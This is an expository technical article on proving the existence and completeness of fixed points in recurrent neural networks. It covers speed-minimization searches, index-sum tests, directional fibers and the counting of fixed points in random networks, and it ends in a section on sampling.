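# Computer-assisted proofs that a recurrent network's fixed points exist and that none was missed

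## What a fixed point of a recurrent network is, and what can be proved about it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for text classification, translation and speech recognition, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in once it gets there, as long as its input stays the same. Researchers often explain a trained network by listing its fixed points, which they find by numerical search. The search alone does not prove that the listed points exist or that the list is complete. For some networks, a computer can help prove both, if the program strictly controls its rounding errors.

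The simplest recurrent network has n neurons, and its state x is a vector with one number for each. At every step each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the state, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at the origin, where its slope is 1. The update is

x → tanh(Wx + b)

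where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector b holds the constants (the biases), and tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Training adjusts W and b. A working network also receives an input u, for instance an encoded word, which adds a further term Bu inside the tanh. Fixed-point analysis holds the input constant, so b can absorb that term. A separate readout, usually linear, turns the state into an output.

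Neuroscientists tend to prefer a continuous-time form, in which the state drifts instead of jumping:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(Wx + b)

The velocity here is zero exactly when x = tanh(Wx + b), which is also the fixed-point condition for the step-by-step network, so the two forms have the same fixed points. A third version applies tanh before the weights: dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + b. Sussillo and Barak (2012) used it in *Opening the Black Box*, the work that popularized fixed-point analysis. Its fixed points correspond one to one with those of the other two. If x is a fixed point of this version, then r = tanh(x) satisfies r = tanh(Wr + b), and Wr + b recovers x.

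A network's fixed points depend on its constant input, so "the fixed points of a network" is shorthand for its fixed points under one stated input. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 neurons to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a different constant input for each. They found one fixed point for each input value, and it existed only under that value.

### Stability, and why researchers look at fixed points

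The network's behavior near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the update. Its entry in row i and column j measures how strongly a small change in coordinate j moves coordinate i one step later. For the tanh network at a fixed point, that entry is (1 − x_i²)W_ij. If all eigenvalues of this matrix have magnitude below 1, small displacements die out and the fixed point is stable (an attractor). If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below, the point is a saddle, which the state approaches along some directions and leaves along others. If all are above 1, the point is a repeller.

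In continuous time, the term −x also pulls the state back, so stability instead requires every eigenvalue of the same matrix to have a real part below 1. The two tests can give different results. For example, a single neuron with weight −2 and no bias has its only fixed point at 0. The continuous-time version settles there, while the step-by-step version flips sign at every step and moves away.

Attractors are natural candidates for memories because a network that settles into one stays there until an input pushes it out. Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-neuron network to store three bits and found a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible contents, with saddles between them that guided switches from one memory to another. Fixed points can also help explain how a network makes decisions. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and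 Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that sort user requests by purpose. They treated each sentence as a path through state space that ends in an outer region aligned with the readout for one purpose, and used the fixed points to describe the dynamics that produce those paths.

There is a further reason to want the list to be right. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task can have very different weights and still share the same arrangement of fixed points. Anyone who compares networks by that arrangement needs to know that no point is missing. (The approach has limits of its own: *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes trained networks that hold discrete memories without fixed-point attractors.)

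### Three claims, tried on one neuron

"We found the fixed points" can mean three different things. Existence means a stated region contains a fixed point. Local uniqueness means the region contains only one. Completeness means no fixed point lies outside the listed regions.

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, proved that the single-neuron map x → tanh(ax) has only the fixed point 0 when 0 < a ≤ 1, and exactly three fixed points when a > 1. For a = 2, these are 0 and roughly ±0.9575. The paper also proves that every nonzero starting state converges to the nonzero fixed point with the same sign. The neuron therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting state.

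Suppose a computer simulation of this neuron from a positive start prints 0.9575. The fixed points are exactly the zeros of h(x) = tanh(2x) − x. Since h is continuous and falls from about +0.047 at x = 0.9 to about −0.036 at x = 1, it must cross zero somewhere in between, which proves existence in the interval [0.9, 1]. The slope of h is negative throughout that interval (between −0.86 and −0.79), so h cannot cross zero twice there, which proves local uniqueness. By symmetry, [−1, −0.9] also contains exactly one fixed point.

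The researcher now has two fixed points with airtight proofs and still lacks the third. Running the neuron forward will not reveal it, because every start other than exactly 0 moves away from 0. Completeness takes an argument about the rest of the line:

- No fixed point lies outside [−1, 1], because tanh has no values there.
- Between 0.4 and 0.9, h stays above 0.04, so that stretch is empty, and so is its mirror image.
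- Between −0.4 and 0.4 the slope of h is positive, so h has at most one zero, and 0 is one.

These three fixed points are therefore the only ones. A search by simulation misses the one that forms the boundary between the two memories and determines how hard a push must be to flip the bit.

A state that barely moves may also have no fixed point near it, as a single neuron with a bias can show. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) studied the neuron x → tanh(wx + b), which for positive w has one fixed point or three, apart from borderline cases with two. When there are three, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. With biases between −8 and −4, a weight of 5 gives one fixed point and a weight of 13 gives three. With a weight of 2, there are three fixed points only while the bias is between about −0.533 and 0.533. At either limit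 two of them merge, and beyond it they vanish. At a bias of 0.54, the only fixed point left is near 0.987, yet at x = −0.711 the state moves by less than 0.004 per step. A program that accepts any state with a small enough speed would wrongly report a fixed point there.

A slow point is a state at which the network's speed is small but not zero. Slow points can be worth studying, and some papers, such as *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), deliberately group them with fixed points. But finding a state with a small speed does not prove that a fixed point exists.

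### A box that holds every fixed point

The completeness argument for one neuron began by throwing away everything outside [−1, 1]. The same step works for a tanh network of any size. At a fixed point each coordinate equals a value of tanh, so every fixed point lies in the box [−1, 1]^n, whatever the weights are. (A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate.) In the version where x = W tanh(x) + b, each coordinate is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1 plus a bias, which gives

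|x_i| ≤ Σ_j |W_ij| + |b_i|.

This box is usually larger, but anyone can compute it directly from the weights.

A bounded box can in principle be searched exhaustively by dividing it into pieces and settling each one, as above. The work rises steeply with the number of neurons, n, because halving every side once produces 2^n pieces, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million for twenty. There can also be many fixed points to find. Two unconnected copies of the neuron x → tanh(2x) have nine fixed points between them: four attractors, four saddles and a repeller. With n copies there are 3^n fixed points, of which only 2^n are attractors, so twenty copies have about 3.5 billion fixed points. Connections between neurons can greatly lower that number, but the size of the network alone does not determine by how much.

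### What theory settles without a search

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map has at least one fixed point in any closed, bounded, convex set that it sends into itself. The tanh update sends the box [−1, 1]^n into itself, so every tanh network has a fixed point, whatever its weights.

Brouwer's theorem also applies to networks that do not use tanh. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, applied it to recurrent-depth models, which pass an internal state through the same block of layers many times before producing an answer. Many such blocks contain a normalization layer, which rescales a vector so that its length stays under a fixed limit. Any continuous layers that follow map these bounded vectors to a bounded set. The whole block therefore maps some large ball into itself, so by the theorem it has a fixed point, however steep the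 layers are.

Without the bound, a fixed point may not exist. A block that adds its output to the incoming state, as standard transformer layers do, has no such limit. If its output is always 1, for example, it computes the map x → x + 1, which has no fixed point. Networks with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, can also lack a fixed point. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor, 2021) gives other conditions for existence that can apply where Brouwer's theorem does not, but its strongest results require every weight and bias to be nonnegative, and trained recurrent networks usually have both positive and negative ones.

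Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that the box contains at least one fixed point, even for a network that stores eight memories. It doesn't give the location of that point or the number of others.

The second easy case, where the map is a contraction, lets us prove much more. A map f is a contraction if there is a number λ < 1 such that f(x) and f(y) are never farther apart than λ times the distance between x and y. Banach's fixed-point theorem, stated in *Advancing the Understanding of Fixed Point Iterations in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), guarantees that a contraction of a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting point in the set. There cannot be two fixed points, because an update would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together. If one update moves a state by a distance d, the fixed point lies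 within d/(1 − λ) of that state, so in this setting a small speed does prove that a fixed point is nearby. With λ = 0.9, for example, a state that moves by 0.001 is at most 0.01 away from the fixed point.

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) explains that the tanh network is a contraction whenever the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, is below 1. This is because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh cannot undo the shrinking by W. A norm below 1 is therefore enough to prove existence, uniqueness and completeness.

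This case excludes the networks that people most want to explain. A network that stores memories as fixed points must have several under the same resting input, but a contraction has only one. Miller and Hardt proved a broader version of this: in a contracting network, the influence of old inputs fades at a fixed rate. If λ = 0.9 and each input can shift the state by at most 1, their bound implies that all inputs from more than 66 steps ago together change the present state by no more than 0.01. Pethick rejects contractions for a related reason, since an update with only one fixed point cannot hold different solutions for different queries.

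Ordinary training produces networks outside the contracting class even when the task does not seem to need one. Miller and Hardt trained networks on language, music and slot-filling tasks (labelling each word of a travel query), and none of the unconstrained networks met their condition. When they retrained the simple tanh-type networks with the norm of W held below 1, performance barely changed. The constraint hurt LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, more clearly on word-level language modelling, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 95.7 to 113.2.

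A network with a norm above 1 can still have only one fixed point, as does the neuron with weight −2, whose norm is 2. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies a larger network, a recurrent image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine. At its fixed points, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian stay below 1 in magnitude while the Jacobian's norm exceeds 1, so the points attract nearby states although the map is not a contraction in the ordinary distance. Eigenvalues at a fixed point only describe the map near that point. The neuron x → tanh(2x) has a strongly attracting fixed point at 0.9575, where its slope is about 0.17, but it also has two other fixed points.

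## A memory network of 1,000 neurons searched by minimizing speed

Simulating a network forward in time leads to its attractors, and simulating it backward leads to its repellers. Neither leads to saddles, because the state leaves a saddle along some directions whichever way time runs. Sussillo and Barak wanted the saddles too, so they replaced simulation with minimization. For a network whose state moves with velocity dx/dt = F(x), they defined

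q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed at the state x. This speed function is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points, stable or not. A program can therefore pick a starting state, move it downhill on q until it can go no lower, and check whether q is zero there.

For the neuron with F(x) = tanh(2x) − x, moving downhill on q from 0.1 leads to 0, the fixed point that simulation misses. Small downhill steps lead to 0 from anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44, and to 0.9575 or −0.9575 from farther out. Which fixed points the search finds therefore depends on the starting states, and a thousand starts above 0.44 would all end at 0.9575.

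### The three-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak trained their 1,000-neuron memory network on a task called the three-bit flip-flop. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its matching input and ignore pulses on the other two.

The network's tanh neurons had random connections, and its three outputs fed back into it. Training changed only the weights that produce the outputs. Because of the feedback, this also added a rank-3 matrix to the effective recurrent weights. Nothing in the training specified that the network should have eight attractors, or saddles between them.

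To search this trained network, Sussillo and Barak ran it through all the transitions between memories and picked 600 states at random from the trajectories. They then switched the inputs off and minimized q from each state. Their optimizer used the gradient of q and an approximation to its second derivatives. The approximation drops a term proportional to the velocity, so it becomes more accurate as the search nears a fixed point.

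The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct points, which the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of F sort into three groups. (In continuous time, an eigenvalue with a positive real part marks an unstable direction.)

- Eight are attractors, one for each memory.
- Two have four unstable directions each.
- The rest are saddles with one unstable direction. The paper doesn't give their number, but subtraction leaves 16.

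The saddles with one unstable direction explain how the network switches memories. Nearby states approach such a saddle along 999 directions and leave along one, toward a different attractor on each side, so the saddle sits on the boundary between two memories. Sussillo and Barak tested this on the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and then crossed over to the new memory.

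Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which the paper contrasts with hand-designed networks that store eight patterns. Each of the two fixed points with four unstable directions seemed to connect three memories, with "no obvious utility".

### Low points of q that are not fixed points

A downhill search stops where the gradient of q is zero. That gradient is the transpose of the Jacobian of F multiplied by the velocity F(x), and it can vanish in three ways:

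- The velocity is zero. The state is a fixed point, and q is zero.
- The velocity is not zero, but every entry of the Jacobian is.
- Neither is zero, but the transposed Jacobian sends this particular velocity to zero.

A local minimum of the speed is a fixed point only if the velocity there is zero. Sussillo and Barak expect most other local minima in large networks to have a Jacobian that is not invertible but not entirely zero, since an entirely zero Jacobian is a much stricter condition. The Jacobian is not invertible in either case, so a state with an exactly zero gradient and an invertible Jacobian must be a fixed point. However, an ordinary numerical search only shows that the gradient is small.

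The paper illustrates a false minimum with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Fixed points satisfy x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a, so there are two when a is negative, one when a is zero, and none when a is positive. With a = 0.3, q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where the velocity is (−0.15, −0.15). Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost of a fixed point. Trajectories funnel into a common path there and slow down without stopping.

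At this ghost q is 0.0225, too large to mistake for zero, but in other cases it is much closer to zero. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (May 2026), Yamaguti and Nakamura studied 100-neuron networks trained to switch between rhythms. They defined q without the factor ½, as the squared distance the state moves in one step, and accepted a state as a fixed point when q was below 10⁻¹⁰.

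A single variable with velocity f(x) = x² + 10⁻⁶ has no fixed point, because f is never zero. Yet at x = 0 the speed is 10⁻⁶ and its square is 10⁻¹², a hundred times smaller than the threshold. Changing the plus to a minus creates fixed points at 0.001 and −0.001 but leaves the speed at x = 0 the same, so the value of q there can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

The same error can occur with the tanh neuron with a weight of 2. At a bias of 0.53285, just past the limit where two of its fixed points vanish, its state still changes by only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per step near x = −0.707, so a search using the threshold would accept a fixed point that no longer exists.

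The points Yamaguti and Nakamura report had q below 10⁻¹⁸, so these examples show what their threshold allows and don't reveal a mistake in their results. A stricter threshold makes such errors rarer but can't exclude them. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop, and x² + 10⁻¹⁶ would pass even that. Excluding such errors requires a separate proof for each candidate after the search.

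Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. If a researcher halves the time step when simulating a continuous-time network, each step covers half the distance. A q computed from single steps then falls to a quarter of its value, although the fixed points are the same.

### The search as software

Users of early programs had to write derivative formulas by hand for each network design. Golub and Sussillo's toolbox *FixedPointFinder* (2018) computes the derivatives automatically, so it works for LSTMs and other complex designs as well as plain tanh networks. To demonstrate it, they trained a 16-unit LSTM on the three-bit flip-flop task and found eight stable fixed points and several saddles that mediate the transitions between them.

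Later toolkits follow the same plan, and the fixed points they list depend on many settings. rnntoolkit, which also has a class called FixedPointFinder, moves all the starting states downhill together. By default, it stops when each has reached q < 10⁻¹² or has practically stopped improving, or after 5,000 steps. It then merges duplicates, with a tolerance of 10⁻³, and discards points far from the starting states. canns draws 1,024 starting states from the network's trajectories, optionally adds noise to them, and keeps the slowest point from each group of duplicates. Its default final threshold for q is 10⁻⁸.

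These are reasonable ways to tidy the output, but they can remove real fixed points. The system dx/dt = x² − 10⁻⁷ has an attractor and a repeller about 0.0006 apart, and a merging distance of 0.001 would combine them into one. Discarding distant points removes any real fixed point outside the region the network usually visits. The step limit can leave points in the output that are not fixed points, because rnntoolkit also returns states that had not converged when the limit stopped the search, so the user has to check their q values.

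Researchers use very different numbers of starting states and speed tolerances. Yamaguti and Nakamura used six starting states for each rhythm they examined, all close to the network's average activity. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 1,000 starting states and counted a point as fixed if its speed was orders of magnitude below normal. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used more than 25,000 starting states to analyze their networks for sorting user requests. *JEDI* (2026) set a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* ranked about 1,000 slow points by speed and examined the stability of the slowest 100.

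More starting states improve the odds of finding a given point, but no number of them guarantees a complete list. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, note that fixed-point analysis comes with no guarantees, although it has been useful in practice. They also give an example of how the list can depend on the settings. They trained a flip-flop network jointly with a simpler model that approximates it, and its slowest points clustered around the eight memories. When they changed the tolerance to admit somewhat faster points, more appeared in between. (They mention one alternative to minimizing q, which uses curves called directional fibers.)

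### Testing the list of 26

A list of fixed points can fail an arithmetic test based on each point's index, which is +1 if the point has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. Attractors have no unstable directions, so their index is +1.

For a single neuron, the velocity is positive far to the left and negative far to the right, so its graph crosses zero downward exactly once more than it crosses upward. Each downward crossing is an attractor, with index +1, and each upward crossing is a repeller, with index −1, so the indices sum to 1. For example, the velocity tanh(2x) − x has three fixed points, with indices +1, −1 and +1.

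The Poincaré–Hopf theorem extends this to any number of neurons. Suppose the flow points inward everywhere on a large sphere, and every fixed point inside is nondegenerate, meaning that the Jacobian of F has no zero eigenvalue there. Then the indices of these fixed points sum to 1. The flip-flop network, dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), meets the condition on the flow. Because tanh is bounded, the length of W tanh(x) is bounded too, so far enough from the origin the term −x dominates and the flow points inward.

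Turning the weights up from zero shows why the sum is always 1. With all weights at zero, the equation is dx/dt = −x, whose only fixed point is an attractor at the origin. As the weights grow, fixed points can appear and disappear, but only in combinations that leave the sum unchanged. Typically, a fixed point of index +1 and one of index −1 appear or vanish together, like the two that merge in the neuron with a bias. No fixed point can enter from outside the sphere, because the flow on the sphere always points inward. *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics* (2022) states the general principle that the flow on the boundary of a region fixes the sum of the indices inside.

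*Applications of the Poincaré–Hopf Theorem* (2019) uses this rule to prove that certain models, including models of epidemics, have exactly one equilibrium. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018) gives a version for recurrent ReLU networks and concludes that the number of fixed points is always odd. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (2018) uses the odd count to detect a missing point. In the networks it studies, no two fixed points have the same set of active neurons. If an even number of fixed points have at least one inactive neuron, there must be one more fixed point, with every neuron active.

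Sussillo and Barak did not apply this test, but their published counts are enough to do so. The eight attractors contribute +8, the two points with four unstable directions contribute +2, and the 16 saddles contribute −16:

8 + 2 − 16 = −6

The sum should be 1. Each missing fixed point can raise it by at most 1, so at least seven are missing.

This conclusion assumes that all 26 points are genuine, that every fixed point is nondegenerate, and that the counts of unstable directions are right, including the 16 obtained by subtraction. Spurious points seem unlikely, since a q near 10⁻³⁰ means a speed near 10⁻¹⁵, about as small as double-precision arithmetic can resolve. Errors in stability are more plausible, because an eigenvalue close to zero could come out with the wrong sign. Each point misclassified in this way changes the sum by 2. Such errors could lower the number of missing points,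 but not to zero, because 26 terms that are each +1 or −1 add up to an even number and so cannot add up to 1.

A symmetry of the network leads to a similar conclusion without any stability analysis. The published equations for the flip-flop network contain no biases, and the search omitted the inputs. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of the state reverses the velocity. The origin is therefore a fixed point, and every other fixed point x has a partner at −x. A complete finite list must contain an odd number of points, but this one has 26, so either the origin is missing or some point on the list lacks its partner.

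The smallest set of additions that satisfies both tests is the origin and three pairs of points, all with index +1. The search could plausibly have missed the origin because the 600 starting states lay on paths between memories, which need not pass near it.

For 47 of the 51 frequencies in the paper's sine-wave network, the search found one fixed point with two unstable directions, which gives the correct sum of 1. For the four slowest frequencies it found two fixed points, so at least one more must exist if both are genuine and none is degenerate. In a third network, trained to average its last two inputs, it found one attractor and one saddle, which give a sum of 0 instead of 1. But Sussillo and Barak were looking for points near the networks' usual trajectories and did not claim that their lists were complete.

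### What a complete list might look like

Three unconnected copies of the neuron tanh(2x) − x store three bits. Their fixed points form a cube, with an attractor at each of the 8 corners, a saddle with one unstable direction on each of the 12 edges, a saddle with two on each of the 6 faces, and a repeller with three at the center. The indices of these 27 points sum to 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, as required.

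Trained networks follow this pattern only loosely. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) found the eight memories arranged in a cube whose details varied between trained networks. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) still uses the cube of eight fixed points as a test case, in a network of 64 neurons. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found saddles with one, two and three unstable directions in networks trained to store three bits, but Sussillo and Barak's list has none with two or three. The seven missing points could be six saddles on the faces of the cube and an origin with an even number of unstable directions, but this is only a guess, since many other combinations would give the right sum.

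Some of a network's fixed points may play no part in how its memory works. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes a hand-designed four-neuron network that stores two bits. The network has two independent halves with five fixed points each, and combining one from each half gives its 25 fixed points. These are 4 attractors, 8 saddles with one unstable direction, 8 with two, 4 with three, and 1 repeller. The sum with alternating signs is 4 − 8 + 8 − 4 + 1 = 1. Only the attractors and the saddles with one unstable direction take part in storing and switching the bits. Sussillo and Barak's account of how their network changes its memories can likewise be right even though their list is incomplete, because the missing fixed points may play no part in those changes.

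A list whose indices do not sum to 1 is incomplete or contains an error, but a list with the right sum may still be incomplete. For the neuron tanh(2x) − x, listing only the attractor at 0.9575 gives a sum of 1, because the indices of the two missing points cancel.

### Slow points that matter to the computation

Minimizing q has a great advantage over dividing a box into pieces, which is impractical in 1,000 dimensions, because 600 downhill searches are still feasible at that size. It also finds slow points, which the network may depend on but a list of exact fixed points would omit.

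The averaging network had 100 neurons and received pulses of varying size at random times. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two, so it had to remember two continuous values. The trained network had a two-dimensional surface of slow points, with q below 10⁻⁴, where a designer might have built a plane of stable fixed points with one dimension for each value. The search found only two fixed points. A trial lasted about 30 seconds, but the drift along the surface was so slow that Sussillo and Barak simulated it for 1,000 seconds to make it visible.

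To test whether the slow points explained the computation, they replaced the network with linear approximations at 2,000 slow points, always using the one nearest to the current state. After a new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into second place. The approximation reproduced these steps with mean squared errors of 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one.

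Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, relied on slow points to study a network that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. As it read, the network stored its running judgment as a position along a line of approximate fixed points. They started from 10,000 states that the network had visited and looked for all slow points, whether or not they were local minima of q. They required the movement at each point to be much smaller than the changes that the linear approximation describes.

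Slow points can also persist when the weights change. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of the averaging network, q rose at every slow point and a fixed point appeared away from the surface. The surface stayed in roughly the same place, and the network still performed its task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

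## Random networks: two searches that disagree, and fixed points too many to list

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, replaced separate downhill searches on q with a walk along a directional fiber, a curve that contains every fixed point.

Their network is the step-by-step tanh network without biases, in which one update moves the state v by f(v) = tanh(Wv) − v. For any nonzero vector c, the fiber of c consists of the states where this movement is parallel to c:

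f(v) = αc

Here α can be any number, including zero. At a fixed point, f(v) is zero, so the equation holds with α = 0 for any c. Every fixed point therefore lies on the fiber of every c. For n neurons, the equation has n components and n + 1 unknowns (α and the n coordinates of v), so its solutions normally form a curve. A program can follow the curve and record a fixed point each time α reaches zero.

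Two unconnected copies of the neuron x → tanh(2x) have nine fixed points, and the fiber of c = (1, 2) is a single winding curve. From the lower left, the curve climbs through the three fixed points with x₁ = −0.9575, goes down through the three with x₁ = 0, and climbs again through the three with x₁ = 0.9575. A program that starts anywhere on this curve and follows it in both directions finds all nine, including the saddles and the repeller.

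With c = (0, 1), the first neuron's value must instead be steady while the second's can be anything, so the fiber consists of three separate vertical lines, each with three fixed points. A program that follows one line finds three fixed points and misses the other six. A randomly chosen c would avoid this case, but a fiber may also include closed loops detached from the main curve, so following one piece to its end doesn't prove that the list is complete.

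### What the step-size theorem guarantees

At each step, the program moves a distance θ along the tangent to the curve. It then uses Newton's method to find a point on the curve that is θ ahead of the old one, measured along that tangent. If θ is too large, Newton's method may converge to a point on a different stretch of the curve, and the program will miss the fixed points in between.

Katz and Reggia proved that a safe step size exists and showed how to compute it. Their theorem requires the weight matrix W to be invertible. It also requires the Jacobian of f(v) − αc, which has n rows and n + 1 columns, to have full rank at the current point, so that the curve has a single tangent there. With c = (1, 1) in the two-neuron example, the rank drops near (0.44, 0.44), where the fiber crosses itself. The program calculates a step size θ* from the Jacobian and from how quickly the slope of tanh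 can change nearby. For every θ up to θ*, a stated neighborhood contains exactly one point of the curve at that distance ahead, and Newton's method converges to it. These points form an unbroken stretch, so the step ends where continuous movement along the curve would have ended.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and applies to one step at a time. It guarantees that the program stays on the piece of the curve where it started, but gives no information about how many other pieces there are.

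### 694 against 476

Katz and Reggia compared their fiber search with an existing solver that minimizes speed. On one network of 64 neurons, the fiber search alone found 694 fixed points and the solver alone found 476. If all of these are genuine, the network has at least 1,170 fixed points, plus any that both searches found. Their report describes no training for the test networks.

Every fixed point lies on the fiber, so all 476 of these points do. The program must therefore have stopped before reaching them, or followed a piece of the curve that doesn't contain them.

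A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations can give a rough estimate of the total number of fixed points, including any that both searches missed. It assumes that the searches are independent and that every fixed point is equally easy to find. If the searches find T and B points, with m in common, the estimated total is TB/m. Here T = 694 + m and B = 476 + m, so the estimate is at least about 2,300 whatever m is. The assumptions are doubtful, though. The true total is probably higher if both searches tend to find the same easy points, and could be lower if they tend to find different ones.

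The counts also depend on what the program accepts as a fixed point. A computer rarely gets exactly zero for f(v), even at the best available approximation to a fixed point, because it rounds every intermediate result. Katz and Reggia derived a bound E(v) on the total rounding error in each coordinate of f(v). At a true fixed point f(v) is exactly zero, so the size of its computed value can't exceed E(v) in any coordinate. The program rejects any point where it does.

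Like any speed threshold, this test can rule out a point but cannot prove that a point is fixed. Its rejections also depend on an estimate of the error in the computer's tanh function, which Katz and Reggia measured at 65,536 sample values instead of proving a bound.

In the fiber searches that Katz and Reggia plotted, every point passed by a wide margin. The baseline's results were mostly clear-cut but included some borderline cases, so they checked whether the fibers' lead could come from wrongly rejected baseline points. On the 64-neuron network, the fibers found 694 fixed points and the baseline found 476, a lead of 218. Counting every rejected baseline point with an error up to about a million times the bound as a separate fixed point would have added only 86 to the baseline's count. Across their networks of 24 to 64 neurons, the number of such points averaged 27.7% of the lead.

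To remove duplicates, the program links two accepted points if they differ by less than 2⁻²¹ (about 5 × 10⁻⁷) in every coordinate, and keeps one point from each linked group. Katz and Reggia chose this distance from experience, and any such distance can merge two distinct fixed points. Neither the test for accepting points nor the rule for merging them proves that a fixed point exists, because both use only values computed at individual points. A proof needs bounds that hold throughout a region, which branch-and-prune methods compute.

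### How many fixed points a random network has

Some networks have too many fixed points to list, so a better search would not always solve the problem. The standard random model is dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x), where each weight in J comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance g²/n, and g is the coupling strength. When n is large, the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius g, so the fixed point at the origin becomes unstable as g passes 1. Above g = 1, the activity of a large network is chaotic.

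Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, calculated how the average number of fixed points changes at the threshold. As the network grows, the average tends to one below the threshold and increases exponentially with n above it.

Their calculation uses the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a random function F:

expected number = ∫ E[ |det F′(x)| δ(F(x)) ] dx

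The delta function δ picks out the states where F is zero, and the determinant of the Jacobian F′ corrects for steepness so that each zero counts once. In one dimension, a steeper curve is near zero over a shorter interval, so the integral of δ there is smaller, and multiplying by the slope cancels this effect.

When g is just above the threshold of 1, all the fixed points are close to the origin, so Wainrib and Touboul used the Jacobian there, −I + J. They calculated its determinant from the disc of eigenvalues and got an average of about exp(n(g − 1)²) fixed points. The exponent per neuron, (g − 1)², also describes how fast nearby trajectories separate in the chaotic network, which they took as a sign that the fixed points help cause the chaos.

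Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to any g above the threshold. They allowed for the flattening of tanh away from the origin and got a much lower rate near the threshold, (16/81)(g − 1)³ per neuron. For 1,000 neurons and g = 1.1, the earlier formula gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000 fixed points, while theirs gives e^0.2, or about 1.2. Both formulas leave out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. Their numerical counts agree with their formula and clearly disagree with the earlier one. The question may not be settled, because *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) again gives a quadratic rate for independent weights. That paper also finds many more fixed points when the two weights between a pair of neurons tend to have opposite signs, and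 fewer when they tend to be alike.

For very strong coupling, the rate found by Stubenrauch and colleagues approaches

−1/π + ln[1 + erf(√(1/π)) e^(1/π)] ≈ 0.264 per neuron

where erf is the error function from statistics. Each extra neuron then multiplies the average number of fixed points by about 1.3. For comparison, each extra unconnected copy of the neuron x → tanh(2x) multiplies it by 3.

Even at a rate well below 0.264, fixed points soon become too numerous to list as networks grow. In one network of 100 neurons with g = 4 and a weak constant input, Stubenrauch and colleagues found about 40,000 fixed points. That is roughly e^10.6, which gives a rate of a little over 0.1 per neuron. At a rate of 0.1, a network of 1,000 neurons, the size of Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, would have e^100 fixed points, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Storing a single byte for each would take about 2.7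 × 10³¹ one-terabyte drives, so no algorithm could list them all, however fast it was.

The theory also places nearly all of a large random network's fixed points in a thin shell around the origin, and its trajectories in a second shell farther out. Most toolkits start their searches from states the network has visited, so they start outside the shell that holds the fixed points. The fixed points still influence the dynamics. When Stubenrauch and colleagues used the nearest known fixed point to predict the network's velocity, the correlation with the true velocity was about 0.5. The journal version, *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025), adds that each fixed point has only a low-dimensional set of unstable directions.

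### Sampling until the count levels off

These formulas give averages over many random networks, so researchers also count the fixed points of individual networks. They usually search from a huge number of starting states until new fixed points become rare.

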